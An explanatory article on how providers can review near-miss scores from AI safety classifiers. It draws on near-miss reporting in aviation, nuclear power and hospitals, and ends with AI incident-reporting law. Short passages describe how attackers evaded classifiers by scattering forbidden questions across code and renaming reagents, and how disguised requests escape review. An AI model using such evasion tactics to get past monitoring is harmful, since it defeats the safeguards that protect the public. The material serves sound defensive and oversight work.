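# Learning from near misses to recalibrate AI safety classifiers

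## How a safety classifier decides, and what counts as a near miss

A safety classifier is an automated filter that decides which content passing through a generative AI model to allow and which to block. Companies that run large language models (providers) use these filters to stop the models from helping with, for example, weapons development or computer break-ins. The filter is usually a separate, smaller AI model. It gives each item a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more risk, and the provider chooses a threshold. The system blocks items that score at or above the threshold, or passes them to a weaker model, and lets the rest through. Near misses are the items that got through but scored only a little below the threshold. A provider can review them to learn what its filter lets past.

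### From text to score

Some classifiers score the user's prompt, some score the model's response, and some score the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why Anthropic moved to scoring them together. Its earlier system had separate classifiers for prompts and responses, and attackers found ways to evade them. They scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, or told the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that the response looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. The replacement, an exchange classifier, scores the prompt first and then keeps scoring the response as the model writes it, taking the prompt into account.

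The same system has a cheaper component that does not process the text at all. A linear probe takes the activations, the internal numbers that the language model computes anyway while it writes, and turns them into a score:

score = σ(W·ψ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here ψ is the list of activations, W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the sum over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) so that one odd word could not get a whole answer flagged. In the finished system, the probe runs on all traffic and escalates anything that scores above its own threshold to a fine-tuned language model. A weighted average of the two results, taken before σ is applied, then determines whether the system refuses. In a month-long trial on live traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about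 5.5% of traffic and the full system refused 0.05%.

Developers who build products on someone else's model often get the scores themselves. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that returns a yes-or-no flag and a separate score for each category of harm, such as harassment or self-harm. In its developer guide, OpenAI defines the score as the model's confidence that the content belongs to the category, and tells developers to treat it as a signal for their own policy, not an automatic decision to block. One reason is that a polite refusal can set off the flag by discussing what it declines to help with.

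The score doesn't determine where the threshold should go. For several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues based the threshold on how many refusals they would tolerate, setting it so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A threshold chosen this way limits refusals without identifying the point at which content becomes dangerous.

### One day of traffic

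Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 exchanges in a day and sets its threshold at 0.80. An exchange counts as harmful if the request or the response is of a kind the provider means to block, whether or not anyone is harmed. The numbers are invented and include the true count of harmful exchanges at each score, which no real provider has.

| Score | Outcome | Items | Harmful items | Share harmful |
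|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or above | Blocked | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | Allowed | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | Allowed | 90,000 | 90 | 0.1% |
| Below 0.20 | Allowed | 900,000 | 90 | 0.01% |
| All traffic | | 1,000,000 | 670 | 0.067% |

The standard measures can all be calculated from this table. Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 670 in a million, or about one exchange in 1,500. Precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful, here 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier blocks, here 400 out of 670, or about 60%. The other 270 harmful items are misses, also called false negatives. The 600 harmless items the classifier blocks are false positives, and the false-positive rate is their share of all harmless traffic, here 600 out of 999,330, or 0.06%.

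It may seem odd that a filter which wrongly blocks only 0.06% of harmless traffic is wrong in 60% of its blocks. The reason is that harmless traffic is so much larger. Writing π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

and when π is tiny, even a small F can outweigh the first term. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, applies this formula to a stream in which 1% of images are synthetic. One detector would have a precision of 57%. An ensemble whose false-positive rate is 9.4 times higher would manage 13%, so nearly nine in ten of its alerts would be false. The effect also runs the other way. If half of the traffic in the worked example were harmful, as in many test sets, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of 99.9%.

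A classifier can have high precision but low recall, so checking only the content it flags can make it look better than it is. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, audited the default moderation of the social network Bluesky, which publishes its moderation labels. They checked 1,000 posts that the service had labelled and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They then read 1,000 posts drawn at random, found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the service had, and put its recall at 22.2%.

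Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. At a threshold of 0.50, the provider in the example would block 10,000 items, 490 of them harmful. Recall would rise to 73% and precision would fall to 4.9%. The jailbreak detector in *SelfGuard* (2026) shows the same pattern on test data, though far more gently: raising its threshold from 0.30 to 0.40 lifted precision from 75% to 88% and lowered recall from 100% to 98%. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards.)

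### The near-miss band

A provider that wants to find its misses cannot read 999,000 allowed exchanges a day, so it focuses on a range of scores just below the threshold, called the near-miss band. In the example, the band runs from 0.50 to 0.80. One item in 100 there is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 in the lowest range. A team that reads all 9,000 items in the band will find 90 misses. It would have to read 900,000 items in the lowest range to find another 90.

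But the band holds only 90 of the 270 misses. The other 180 scored lower, where harmful items are rarer but traffic is much heavier, and 0.01% of 900,000 items is 90, the same as 1% of 9,000. A provider that reviewed only the band would know of 490 harmful items, the 400 it blocked and the 90 it found, and would estimate its recall at 400/490, or about 82%. The true figure is 400/670, or about 60%. Reviewing the band more carefully would not reveal the error, because the other 180 misses are outside it.

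The band is also useful only if the scores are spread out enough for some to fall inside it. A classifier that scored nearly every item close to 0 or 1 would leave the band almost empty, however many harmful items it missed. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) built a classifier for text and images whose scoring function is meant to stay smooth, so scores can fall in the middle of the range.

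### Scores and probabilities

A score of 0.70 means a 70% chance of harm only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the items it scores at 0.70 are harmful. The classifier in the example is poorly calibrated. If it were calibrated, at least half of the 9,000 items in the band, or 4,500, would be harmful, but only 90 are. A threshold only requires the classifier to rank items well, and this one still does, since the share of harmful items falls at least tenfold with each step down the table.

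The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) uses for classifiers built on language models. It sorts items into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items. If the same calculation compares the score with the share of harmful items instead, the error in the worked example could be as low as 0.023, which looks excellent, even though the scores in the near-miss band are at least 49 percentage points too high. The band is less than 1% of traffic, so it has little effect on the weighted average.

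A well-calibrated model can still miss many harmful items. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave language models the same items from seven safety benchmarks and asked them to flag the unsafe ones. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful items but had the lowest calibration error of the five models in the main ranking. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items. All six general-purpose models tested were overconfident. Rescaling each model's confidence with a single fitted number cut its calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed none of its decisions, including the misses.

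### The safety margin

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5, uses the term "safety margin" for content that is probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway to catch more harmful content. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A companion post sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. It says the margin overlaps heavily with the class Anthropic calls low-risk dual use, which includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic can widen or narrow the margin. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a similar margin for biology, where blocked requests go to a less capable model, so the user still gets some answer.

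In the worked example, the provider could widen its margin by lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50. It would then catch 90 more harmful items and block 8,910 more harmless ones, or 99 for each additional harmful item caught. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how harmful those 90 items are, which the scores don't show.

The safety margin lies above the blocking threshold, and the near-miss band lies below it. So if a provider has set a wide margin and the classifier ranks content well, an item that scores just below the threshold should be even more clearly harmless than the content in the margin. Similarly, even though a jailbreak gets a user past the filter, Anthropic calls it minor if the content it unlocks falls within the safety margin, because such content is very unlikely to be harmful.

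### Three things called a near miss

The term "near miss" comes from workplace and industrial safety, where it has a narrower meaning. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, uses it in its guidance page *Incident Investigation* as another name for a close call, in which nobody was injured but a small change in the situation could have injured a worker. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine all collect reports of such events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) applies the idea to AI. It divides incidents into harm events, which caused harm, and near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. Hazards are the flaws in a system that make either kind of incident possible. A classifier's blind spot would be a hazard.

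For a classifier, a near miss is an allowed item whose score fell in the band, whatever a later review finds. This definition is practical because every item has a score immediately, while a person may need time to establish the outcome. However, it covers three different kinds of item.

Most items in the band are harmless but look risky (8,910 of the 9,000 in the example). A student asking about a famous old software flaw, or an analyst taking malware apart to see how it works, uses much the same vocabulary as an attacker. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on harmless requests matched by topic to harmful ones. With thresholds carried over from other data, its main probes blocked most of the harmless requests. Reviewing such items can show a provider what kinds of harmless content its classifier scores as risky, but they aren't near misses in the safety engineering sense, because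 nothing bad was about to happen.

The other 90 items are harmful, and in some cases the model may have given real help that someone then used to do harm. In safety engineering, such a case is an accident, and Wei and Heim would record it as a harm event. Filing it as a near miss because its score was 0.78 would seriously understate what happened.

In the remaining cases, harmful content gets past the classifier but something else stops it. The model may refuse, because it is separately trained to decline dangerous requests, or a later check for misuse may catch the user in time. Only these cases are near misses in the engineering sense, and they can occur at any score. For example, a malware request that scores 0.05 and that the model refuses is a near miss in this sense, though its score is far outside the band.

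The scores cannot show how many of the 90 were accidents and how many were averted harms. Transcripts record refusals, but usually not what users did with an answer afterward. The distinction also matters outside the company. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that most policy definitions of an AI incident, including those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, require harm to have happened, so an averted harm would fall outside them.

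### Why a score near the threshold is not a close call

In aviation, a near miss involves an actual distance between two aircraft, and a smaller distance means more danger. A classifier's score doesn't track danger in the same way, partly because it commonly measures how likely content is to be harmful and leaves out how bad the harm would be. Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to the filters on its Gemini models, illustrates the difference with two sentences. "The robot punched me" might have the higher probability of being unsafe, while "The robot slashed me up" might be more severe. These filters block on probability alone. Google's *Safety and content filters*, for its business customers, documents a version that also returns a severity score. One sample response there flags dangerous content with 95% confidence but a severity of only 0.43. An item just under the threshold may therefore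 be almost certain to cause trivial harm, while one far below it may have a small chance of causing terrible harm.

Changing the threshold can also change whether an exchange counts as a near miss. If the provider in the example lowered its threshold to 0.75, an exchange that scored 0.78 would go from a near miss to a block, even though the danger it posed had not changed.

Attackers also try to lower the scores their requests receive. Disguised reagents and scattered questions got past Anthropic's older classifiers because the filters detected nothing alarming in them. Even without an adversary, classifiers make errors far from the threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts how often a classifier is wrong while more than 90% confident, and finds that some of the strongest classifiers by other measures do comparatively badly on this one. For a harmful item, such an error means a score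 below 0.10. *The Entanglement Wall* therefore advises against letting a low score switch off other controls, such as rate limits and human review. In the worked example, a well-disguised harmful request would be among the 900,000 lowest-scoring exchanges, so a team that read every item in the near-miss band would never see it.

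## Near-miss reporting in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Airlines, nuclear regulators and hospitals studied near misses long before safety classifiers existed. They use the term in the engineering sense, to mean a harm that was averted. Some of their methods rely on voluntary reports and others on automatic records.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in poor visibility when it hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots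 at other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was created in response and began operating in April 1976.

Anyone can file a report, including controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators, though airline and air taxi pilots sent more than half of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, pays for the system, but the reports go to NASA, which cannot. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA circular that sets out the rules, explains that an outside recipient could protect the anonymity of everyone involved, so more people would report. The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for the reports or use them in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents.

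Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from some other source, it can still make a formal finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
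- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The second condition largely confines the immunity to near misses.

The *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA processes reports. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They refer crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names still attached, and the FAA receives both. They group the remaining reports by event and choose which ones to analyze fully, sometimes phoning the reporter to clarify a detail. NASA sends back the top strip of the form, which has the reporter's name and address, as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It also removes identifying details from the text and destroys the original. Fully analyzed reports then enter a public database.

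When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. By the end of 2023 it had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. NASA cannot order repairs, and many of the resulting changes are small. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake the pavement for a taxiway. After another, the FAA acknowledged that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern.

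The database is a poor measure of how often things go wrong, because nobody knows what share of events people report. It can still provide a minimum count of events. People reported 34,404 altitude overshoots between 1988 and 1994, so at least that many occurred.

### Flight-data monitoring

A voluntary reporting system misses whatever the crew did not notice or chose not to report. Flight-data monitoring, which US airlines call flight operational quality assurance (FOQA), avoids this by using the aircraft's sensor records. Software checks the data from each flight against preset limits and records every breach. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004) presented the method as a way to learn from routine flights instead of accidents.

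FAA guidance describes several levels for each type of event, according to how far the flight departs from the norm. *FOQA Research Brief 2025* (2023), from the aviation consultancy ARGUS, gives a sample policy in which an aircraft below 1,000 feet crosses the top limit if it descends faster than 1,200 feet per minute for four seconds. The airline's monitoring manager then gets a message and decides how to investigate. Crossing either of the two lower limits sends no message, but the system records it for statistics that the airline receives regularly.

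Flight data monitoring is much closer to a classifier's score log than pilot reports are, because it measures every flight without relying on anyone to volunteer information. Its lower limits mark a band of milder events, much as a provider defines a band of near-miss scores. However, exceeding a flight-data limit does not stop the aircraft, whereas crossing a classifier's threshold blocks the exchange. Also, a faster descent close to the ground leaves less time to recover, while a higher classifier score need not mean worse harm.

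Automatic records also miss some errors. A crew that misreads a clearance and descends to the wrong altitude at a normal rate doesn't exceed the descent-rate limit, and the sensor data won't show why the crew misread the clearance. Airlines can revise the limits as they learn, and the Nigeria Civil Aviation Authority's *Flight Data Analysis Programme* tells airlines to keep reviewing them. But somebody has to think of a hazard before setting a limit for it, which is one reason airlines also use voluntary reports.

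Confidentiality is still needed when data is collected automatically. US airlines choose whether to run programs that record flight data this way, and the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) protects the information the agency receives from them.

### How close to a meltdown

In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. Operators brought the reactor under control. In March 1979, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. An expert committee had urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1978 to analyze such precursors, and the inquiry after the accident called for a systematic review of operating experience across the industry. These recommendations led to the Accident Sequence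 Precursor program.

The program asks, for each serious malfunction at a US reactor, how likely it was to end in damage to the core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out two measures. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate a conditional core damage probability:

CCDP = P(core damage | the disturbance and the failures that came with it)

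To calculate it, they list the chains of further failures that would have led to core damage, multiply the probabilities along each chain, and (roughly) add the results. Anything that failed in the real event gets a failure probability of 1. Equipment that worked keeps its ordinary chance of failing, because it might not have worked, so a backup generator that started on the day still contributes to the risk.

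If equipment was broken but nothing disturbed the plant, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted:

ΔCDP ≈ (λ₁ − λ₀) × T

Here λ₁ is the expected yearly rate of core damage with the fault, λ₀ is the normal rate, and T is the fault's duration in years. For example, a hypothetical fault that raised the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year for three months would have a ΔCDP of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

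The NRC classes an event as a precursor if its value is at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. For disturbances, the cutoff is the plant's own value for a permanent loss of feedwater or of the condenser, if that is higher. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at 10⁻⁴ or above and "significant" at 10⁻³ or above, and it reports significant precursors to Congress.

The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) is an example of the method. It describes a storm on August 10, 2020, whose winds damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically and two diesel generators took over. That night, debris clogged a strainer in the cooling water supply to one of the generators, and operators bypassed the strainer. They restored outside power to the safety equipment about 25 hours after the blackout began, and the core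 was not damaged.

For the calculation, the analysts set the probability of the power loss to 1. They also treated the strainer as clogged and assumed that no outside power would return in the first 12 hours. The generators kept their ordinary chance of failing. These are the main routes by which the core could then have been damaged:

| What else would have had to go wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
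| Both generators fail, and so do both high-pressure cooling systems | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Both generators fail, and operators cannot vent the containment | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Both generators fail, and so do the portable backup generators | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Both generators fail, and operators don't declare the extended blackout that triggers the backup plan | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| At least one generator works, but cooling fails in one of two other ways | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
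| All smaller routes | about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

These add up to a little over 6 × 10⁻⁴. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the analysts reported a mean of 8 × 10⁻⁴, about 1 in 1,250, with a range from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³. So the event was an important precursor, just short of significant. That result depends heavily on how much credit is given to the portable equipment. Without it, the probability would have been 7.8 × 10⁻³, almost ten times as high.

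Using a probability keeps many minor events from hiding a few serious ones. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), US plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, including the Iowa storm, accounted for about 65% of the total risk but would have received less than 3% of the weight in a simple count.

The same could be true of the 90 harmful exchanges in the near-miss band of the worked example. Suppose 89 of them each had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a serious injury, and the other had a one-in-a-thousand chance. That single exchange would account for 92% of the risk. A provider has no equivalent of the NRC's plant models for calculating such chances. It would need to know whether the answer was correct, whether the user had the means to act on it, and what else could have prevented an injury.

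### Heinrich's ratio

People who argue for collecting near misses often cite a ratio from Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Heinrich wrote that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers have long drawn this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. They usually take it to mean that minor and serious events share causes, so a company can prevent major injuries by working on the accidents that injure no one.

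There is little evidence for the ratio itself. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant who reviewed Heinrich's work in the journal *Professional Safety* in 2011, could not find the records it was based on, and noted that Heinrich's description of the ratio changed between editions. Later counts gave other figures. Frank Bird's 1969 analysis of about 1.75 million accident reports is the source of a ratio of 1 serious injury to 10 minor ones, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. There is also no obvious reason for a single ratio to hold across hazards, since 300 falls on level ground would not cause the same number of deaths as 300 contacts with a high-voltage line.

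The separate claim that near misses and accidents share causes has better support. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) compared near misses, damage and injuries on British railways, and found that the proportions differed significantly for only 3 of the 21 types of cause they examined. The two crews near Dulles and the two stuck valves also fit this pattern, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Investigators found the earlier event in each case by working backward from a disaster, and they search less hard for near misses that led to nothing.

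Other evidence suggests that minor incidents are a poor stand-in for major ones. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) compared US airlines and found that those with more nonfatal incidents did not have higher passenger death rates; if anything, the correlation was negative. Fatal crashes are too rare for this to be conclusive. The standard example from industry is BP's refinery at Texas City, where a tower overfilled with flammable liquid and the resulting explosion killed 15 people in 2005. Preventing slips and cuts does little to prevent such accidents, but an independent panel led by James Baker, the former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its processes were safe.

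The claim that near misses and accidents share causes seems most plausible within a single hazard. If one crew misunderstands a landing approach and survives, the next crew may make the same mistake and die, but a badly loaded baggage cart is almost no evidence about that risk. An AI provider's near misses are therefore best kept separate by type of harm. If a classifier misses half as much harassment as before, that is no reason to think it also misses fewer requests for help with pathogens. Statisticians can sometimes extrapolate from moderate events to extreme ones, but only with a measure that tracks severity.

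### What hospitals learned about counting reports

Hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation and then checked the reports against independent records of the same events, which airlines can rarely do. Ali Baba-Akbari Sari and colleagues (2007) reviewed the case notes for 1,006 admissions to an English hospital. Together, the notes and the hospital's reporting system revealed 324 safety incidents, of which the reporting system had captured 54 (17%). Staff had reported an even smaller share of the harmful cases, only six of the 110 admissions in which an incident harmed the patient.

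American studies found much the same. David Classen and colleagues (2011) found 354 adverse events in a structured search of patient records at three hospitals, while voluntary reports had picked up four. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital reporting systems captured 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often hadn't thought of an event as something to report. Fear of blame is therefore only part of the problem, so immunity alone would not solve it.

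The reports still had some value, because 21 of the 54 incidents reported in the English study did not appear in the case notes. A nurse who catches the wrong drug before giving it may leave no trace in the patient's record.

If people report only a fraction of events, the number of reports depends on two things:

reports = events × share reported

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 incidents in a year and staff report 10% of them. The next year it has 800 incidents and staff report 20%, so reports rise from 100 to 160 even though the hospital has become safer. Amy Edmondson (1996) found a similar effect in a study of drug errors on hospital wards. The better-led wards had higher recorded error rates, apparently because their nurses were more willing to discuss mistakes.

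A rising count can also reflect more activity or more danger. The Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, in its *Summary ASR 2025*, attributes the growth in reports since 2019 to a better reporting culture and more air traffic, but also to a new hazard, the spreading disruption of GPS signals. In the United States, reports to the ASRS fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, so the drop does not mean that each flight had become 39% safer.

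Classifier logs have the same weakness at a later stage. The provider in the worked example records all 9,000 exchanges in its near-miss band, but it learns which are harmful only when someone reads them. If reviewers go from reading a random third of the band to reading all of it, the number of confirmed misses will rise from about 30 to 90, even if the classifier and the traffic stay the same.

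### What carries over to classifiers

The most important difference is that an AI provider can record near misses without relying on anyone to report them. Aviation needed immunity, a form with a tear-off identity strip, and NASA to collect the reports before people would disclose what only they knew. A classifier scores every exchange, including those its users would rather hide, although the provider does have to keep the scores.

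Voluntary reports would still help with the 180 misses that scored below the band, which the score log doesn't distinguish from the 989,820 harmless exchanges that also scored below it. A deployer who spots a dangerous answer, or an outside researcher who finds a jailbreak, can report it directly, much as a pilot can describe a misread clearance that crossed no limit. Deployers and researchers need a place to send these reports and some assurance that the reports won't be used against them.

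Independent review is harder to reproduce for AI classifiers. NASA analysts have no airline's interests to protect, and the NRC's precursor reviews are separate from the plants' own. A provider that reviews its own near misses decides what counts as harmful, how much to read, and whether to tell anyone. It may also start to treat a long run of harmless near misses as proof that its threshold is safe, a habit that sociologists call the normalization of deviance.

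Publishing near misses is riskier for classifiers than for aviation because attackers adapt. The warning about the mountain near Dulles could only help pilots. If a provider published the prompts that had slipped past its classifier, as NASA publishes accounts of near collisions, it would be giving attackers instructions that worked until it fixed the flaw. Attackers can also probe a classifier repeatedly and reuse whatever works, so a weakness that appears once in the log may appear a thousand times the following week. Past frequencies are therefore a less reliable guide to attacks than to natural hazards such as storms.

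Outcomes are also harder for an AI provider to see. Aviation investigators know whether the aircraft landed, and hospital reviewers can consult the patient's notes. An AI provider has only the transcript, and any harm may happen months later and far away, where nobody connects it with the conversation.

### What AI incident rules require

Under some laws, including the EU's AI Act, an incident must have caused harm before it has to be reported. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes two duties to report such incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring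 or medical devices. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include the most capable chatbots.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers of these models can meet their obligations, and gives near misses a subordinate role. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the law firm act legal, lists the contents of a serious-incident report. The ninth item is any pattern from the provider's monitoring that may be connected with the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". The initial report needs only the first seven items. A provider therefore has to include near-miss data only when a serious incident has already occurred, and can supply it after the first report. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports that follows the code's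 list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Three of the four kinds of incident the law defines require actual harm: death or injury from unauthorized access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth kind covers near misses, because it requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This rule is narrow and would not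 cover a user who tricks a classifier into allowing a request.

New York's RAISE Act was originally much broader. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted events that caused no harm as safety incidents if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. These events included the theft of model weights and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. A serious classifier failure could plausibly have qualified, and the developer would have had 72 hours to disclose it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. A definition modeled on California's would leave out most of those harmless events, but the 72-hour deadline is still shorter than California's.

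None of these laws would require the provider in the worked example to report its near-miss band. Even the 90 harmful exchanges would normally go unreported unless the provider learned that one of them had contributed to a death or other listed harm, and it tends to lack that information.

Voluntary schemes are more open to near misses. The OECD, whose reporting framework the Commission says it wants to align with, has a separate category of "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection begun in 2020, accepts "near harm" as well as harm, but it relies heavily on news coverage, which rarely includes requests that slip past a filter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement in 2025 under which member companies share information about vulnerabilities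 and threats. That could include a new way of evading classifiers before anyone has used it to do harm. The agreement addresses the problem that Flight 514 exposed, where one company knew about a danger and the others didn't, but the members decide what to share. They also have less to gain from sharing than a pilot does, because an industry group has no penalties to waive.

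## Recording allowed content and giving it a second look

How much a provider can learn from a near miss depends on what it recorded at the time. The filter's score takes up a few bytes, while the conversation takes more room and may be private. A person or a model then has to give the conversation a second look to determine whether the filter made a mistake.

### What to record

A log entry for one exchange in the near-miss band of the worked example might hold the following:

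| What to record | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.78 | Placing the exchange in the band |
| Score from each component | Probe 0.90, larger classifier 0.53 | Finding exchanges on which the components disagreed |
| Versions | Classifier 4, model 7 | Keeping scores from different versions apart |
| Threshold in force | 0.80 | Explaining the decision after the threshold has moved |
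| Decision, and whether blocking was on | Allowed, blocking on | Telling a miss from an exemption |
| Context | Prompt, response, earlier turns, account | Judging whether the exchange was harmful |

If the provider had logged only its decisions, its record of the day would list 1,000 blocked exchanges and 999,000 allowed ones, without distinguishing the 9,000 in the band from the 990,000 below it. Nobody could work out what a different threshold would have done. With the scores, the provider can calculate how many exchanges any threshold would have blocked, such as 10,000 at 0.50. It also needs the text to learn that only 90 of the extra 9,000 were harmful.

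Keeping the text and discarding the scores is not much better. The provider could recompute the scores only if it still had the same version of the classifier. Rerunning a probe would also require the same version of the language model, because a probe reads that model's activations.

Replaying the log tests a lower threshold better than a higher one. The exchanges that a lower threshold would newly block are all in the log with complete responses. But the system cut off the exchanges that a higher threshold would newly allow, so a reviewer has to guess what the model would have written. Running a classifier in shadow, where it scores live traffic but cannot block it, avoids this problem. Cunningham and colleagues ran their month-long trial this way.

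A classifier that follows a response as the model writes it produces a series of scores. In their tests on recorded jailbreaks, the same researchers counted an attack as stopped if any score crossed the threshold, so the highest score is the one to log.

The log records whether blocking was on because some customers are exempt. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on its defenses against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, says the company lets some manually vetted users work without the real-time classifiers. If the log didn't mark these users' traffic, an allowed exchange with a score of 0.95 would look like a serious failure of the filter.

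According to the same document, a novice trying to build such a weapon would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Each question might look innocent on its own, so the log needs an account identifier to connect them.

### Exchanges that a cascade escalates and then clears

A classifier cascade gives part of the traffic a second look before the user has seen the whole answer. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, examines what the probe escalates. The final score gives the two nearly equal weight. With z for each component's output before σ is applied,

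z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The exchange in the table above scored 0.90 on the probe and 0.53 on the larger classifier, which combine to 0.78. Scores of 0.50 on the probe and 0.94 on the classifier would also combine to 0.78. A reviewer would want to know which pair produced the result, since they point to faults in different components.

The cascade is meant to save money. A probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with only four billion parameters needs about eight billion. An earlier version of the cascade used a small language model instead of the probe. That model sent about 10% of traffic onward and accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it had to process all traffic. Replacing it with a probe cut the cost to about an eighth. The finished system uses 3.5% of the computing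 power that Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers needed, whereas a single exchange classifier processing all traffic would use 150%.

Escalation does not block anyone, so it is acceptable for the probe to be wrong often. At the rates in the trial, a million exchanges would produce 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. The other 54,500 escalated exchanges would be allowed, and each would already have a score from every component. Many would not be near misses, because their final scores would be far below the threshold. But a provider can sort them by final score and read from the top, or select those on which the components disagreed most.

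Disagreements are promising because the components tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the scores of two separate language-model classifiers correlated with each other. Many disagreements will still turn out to be harmless, because the probe also flagged more ordinary scientific requests.

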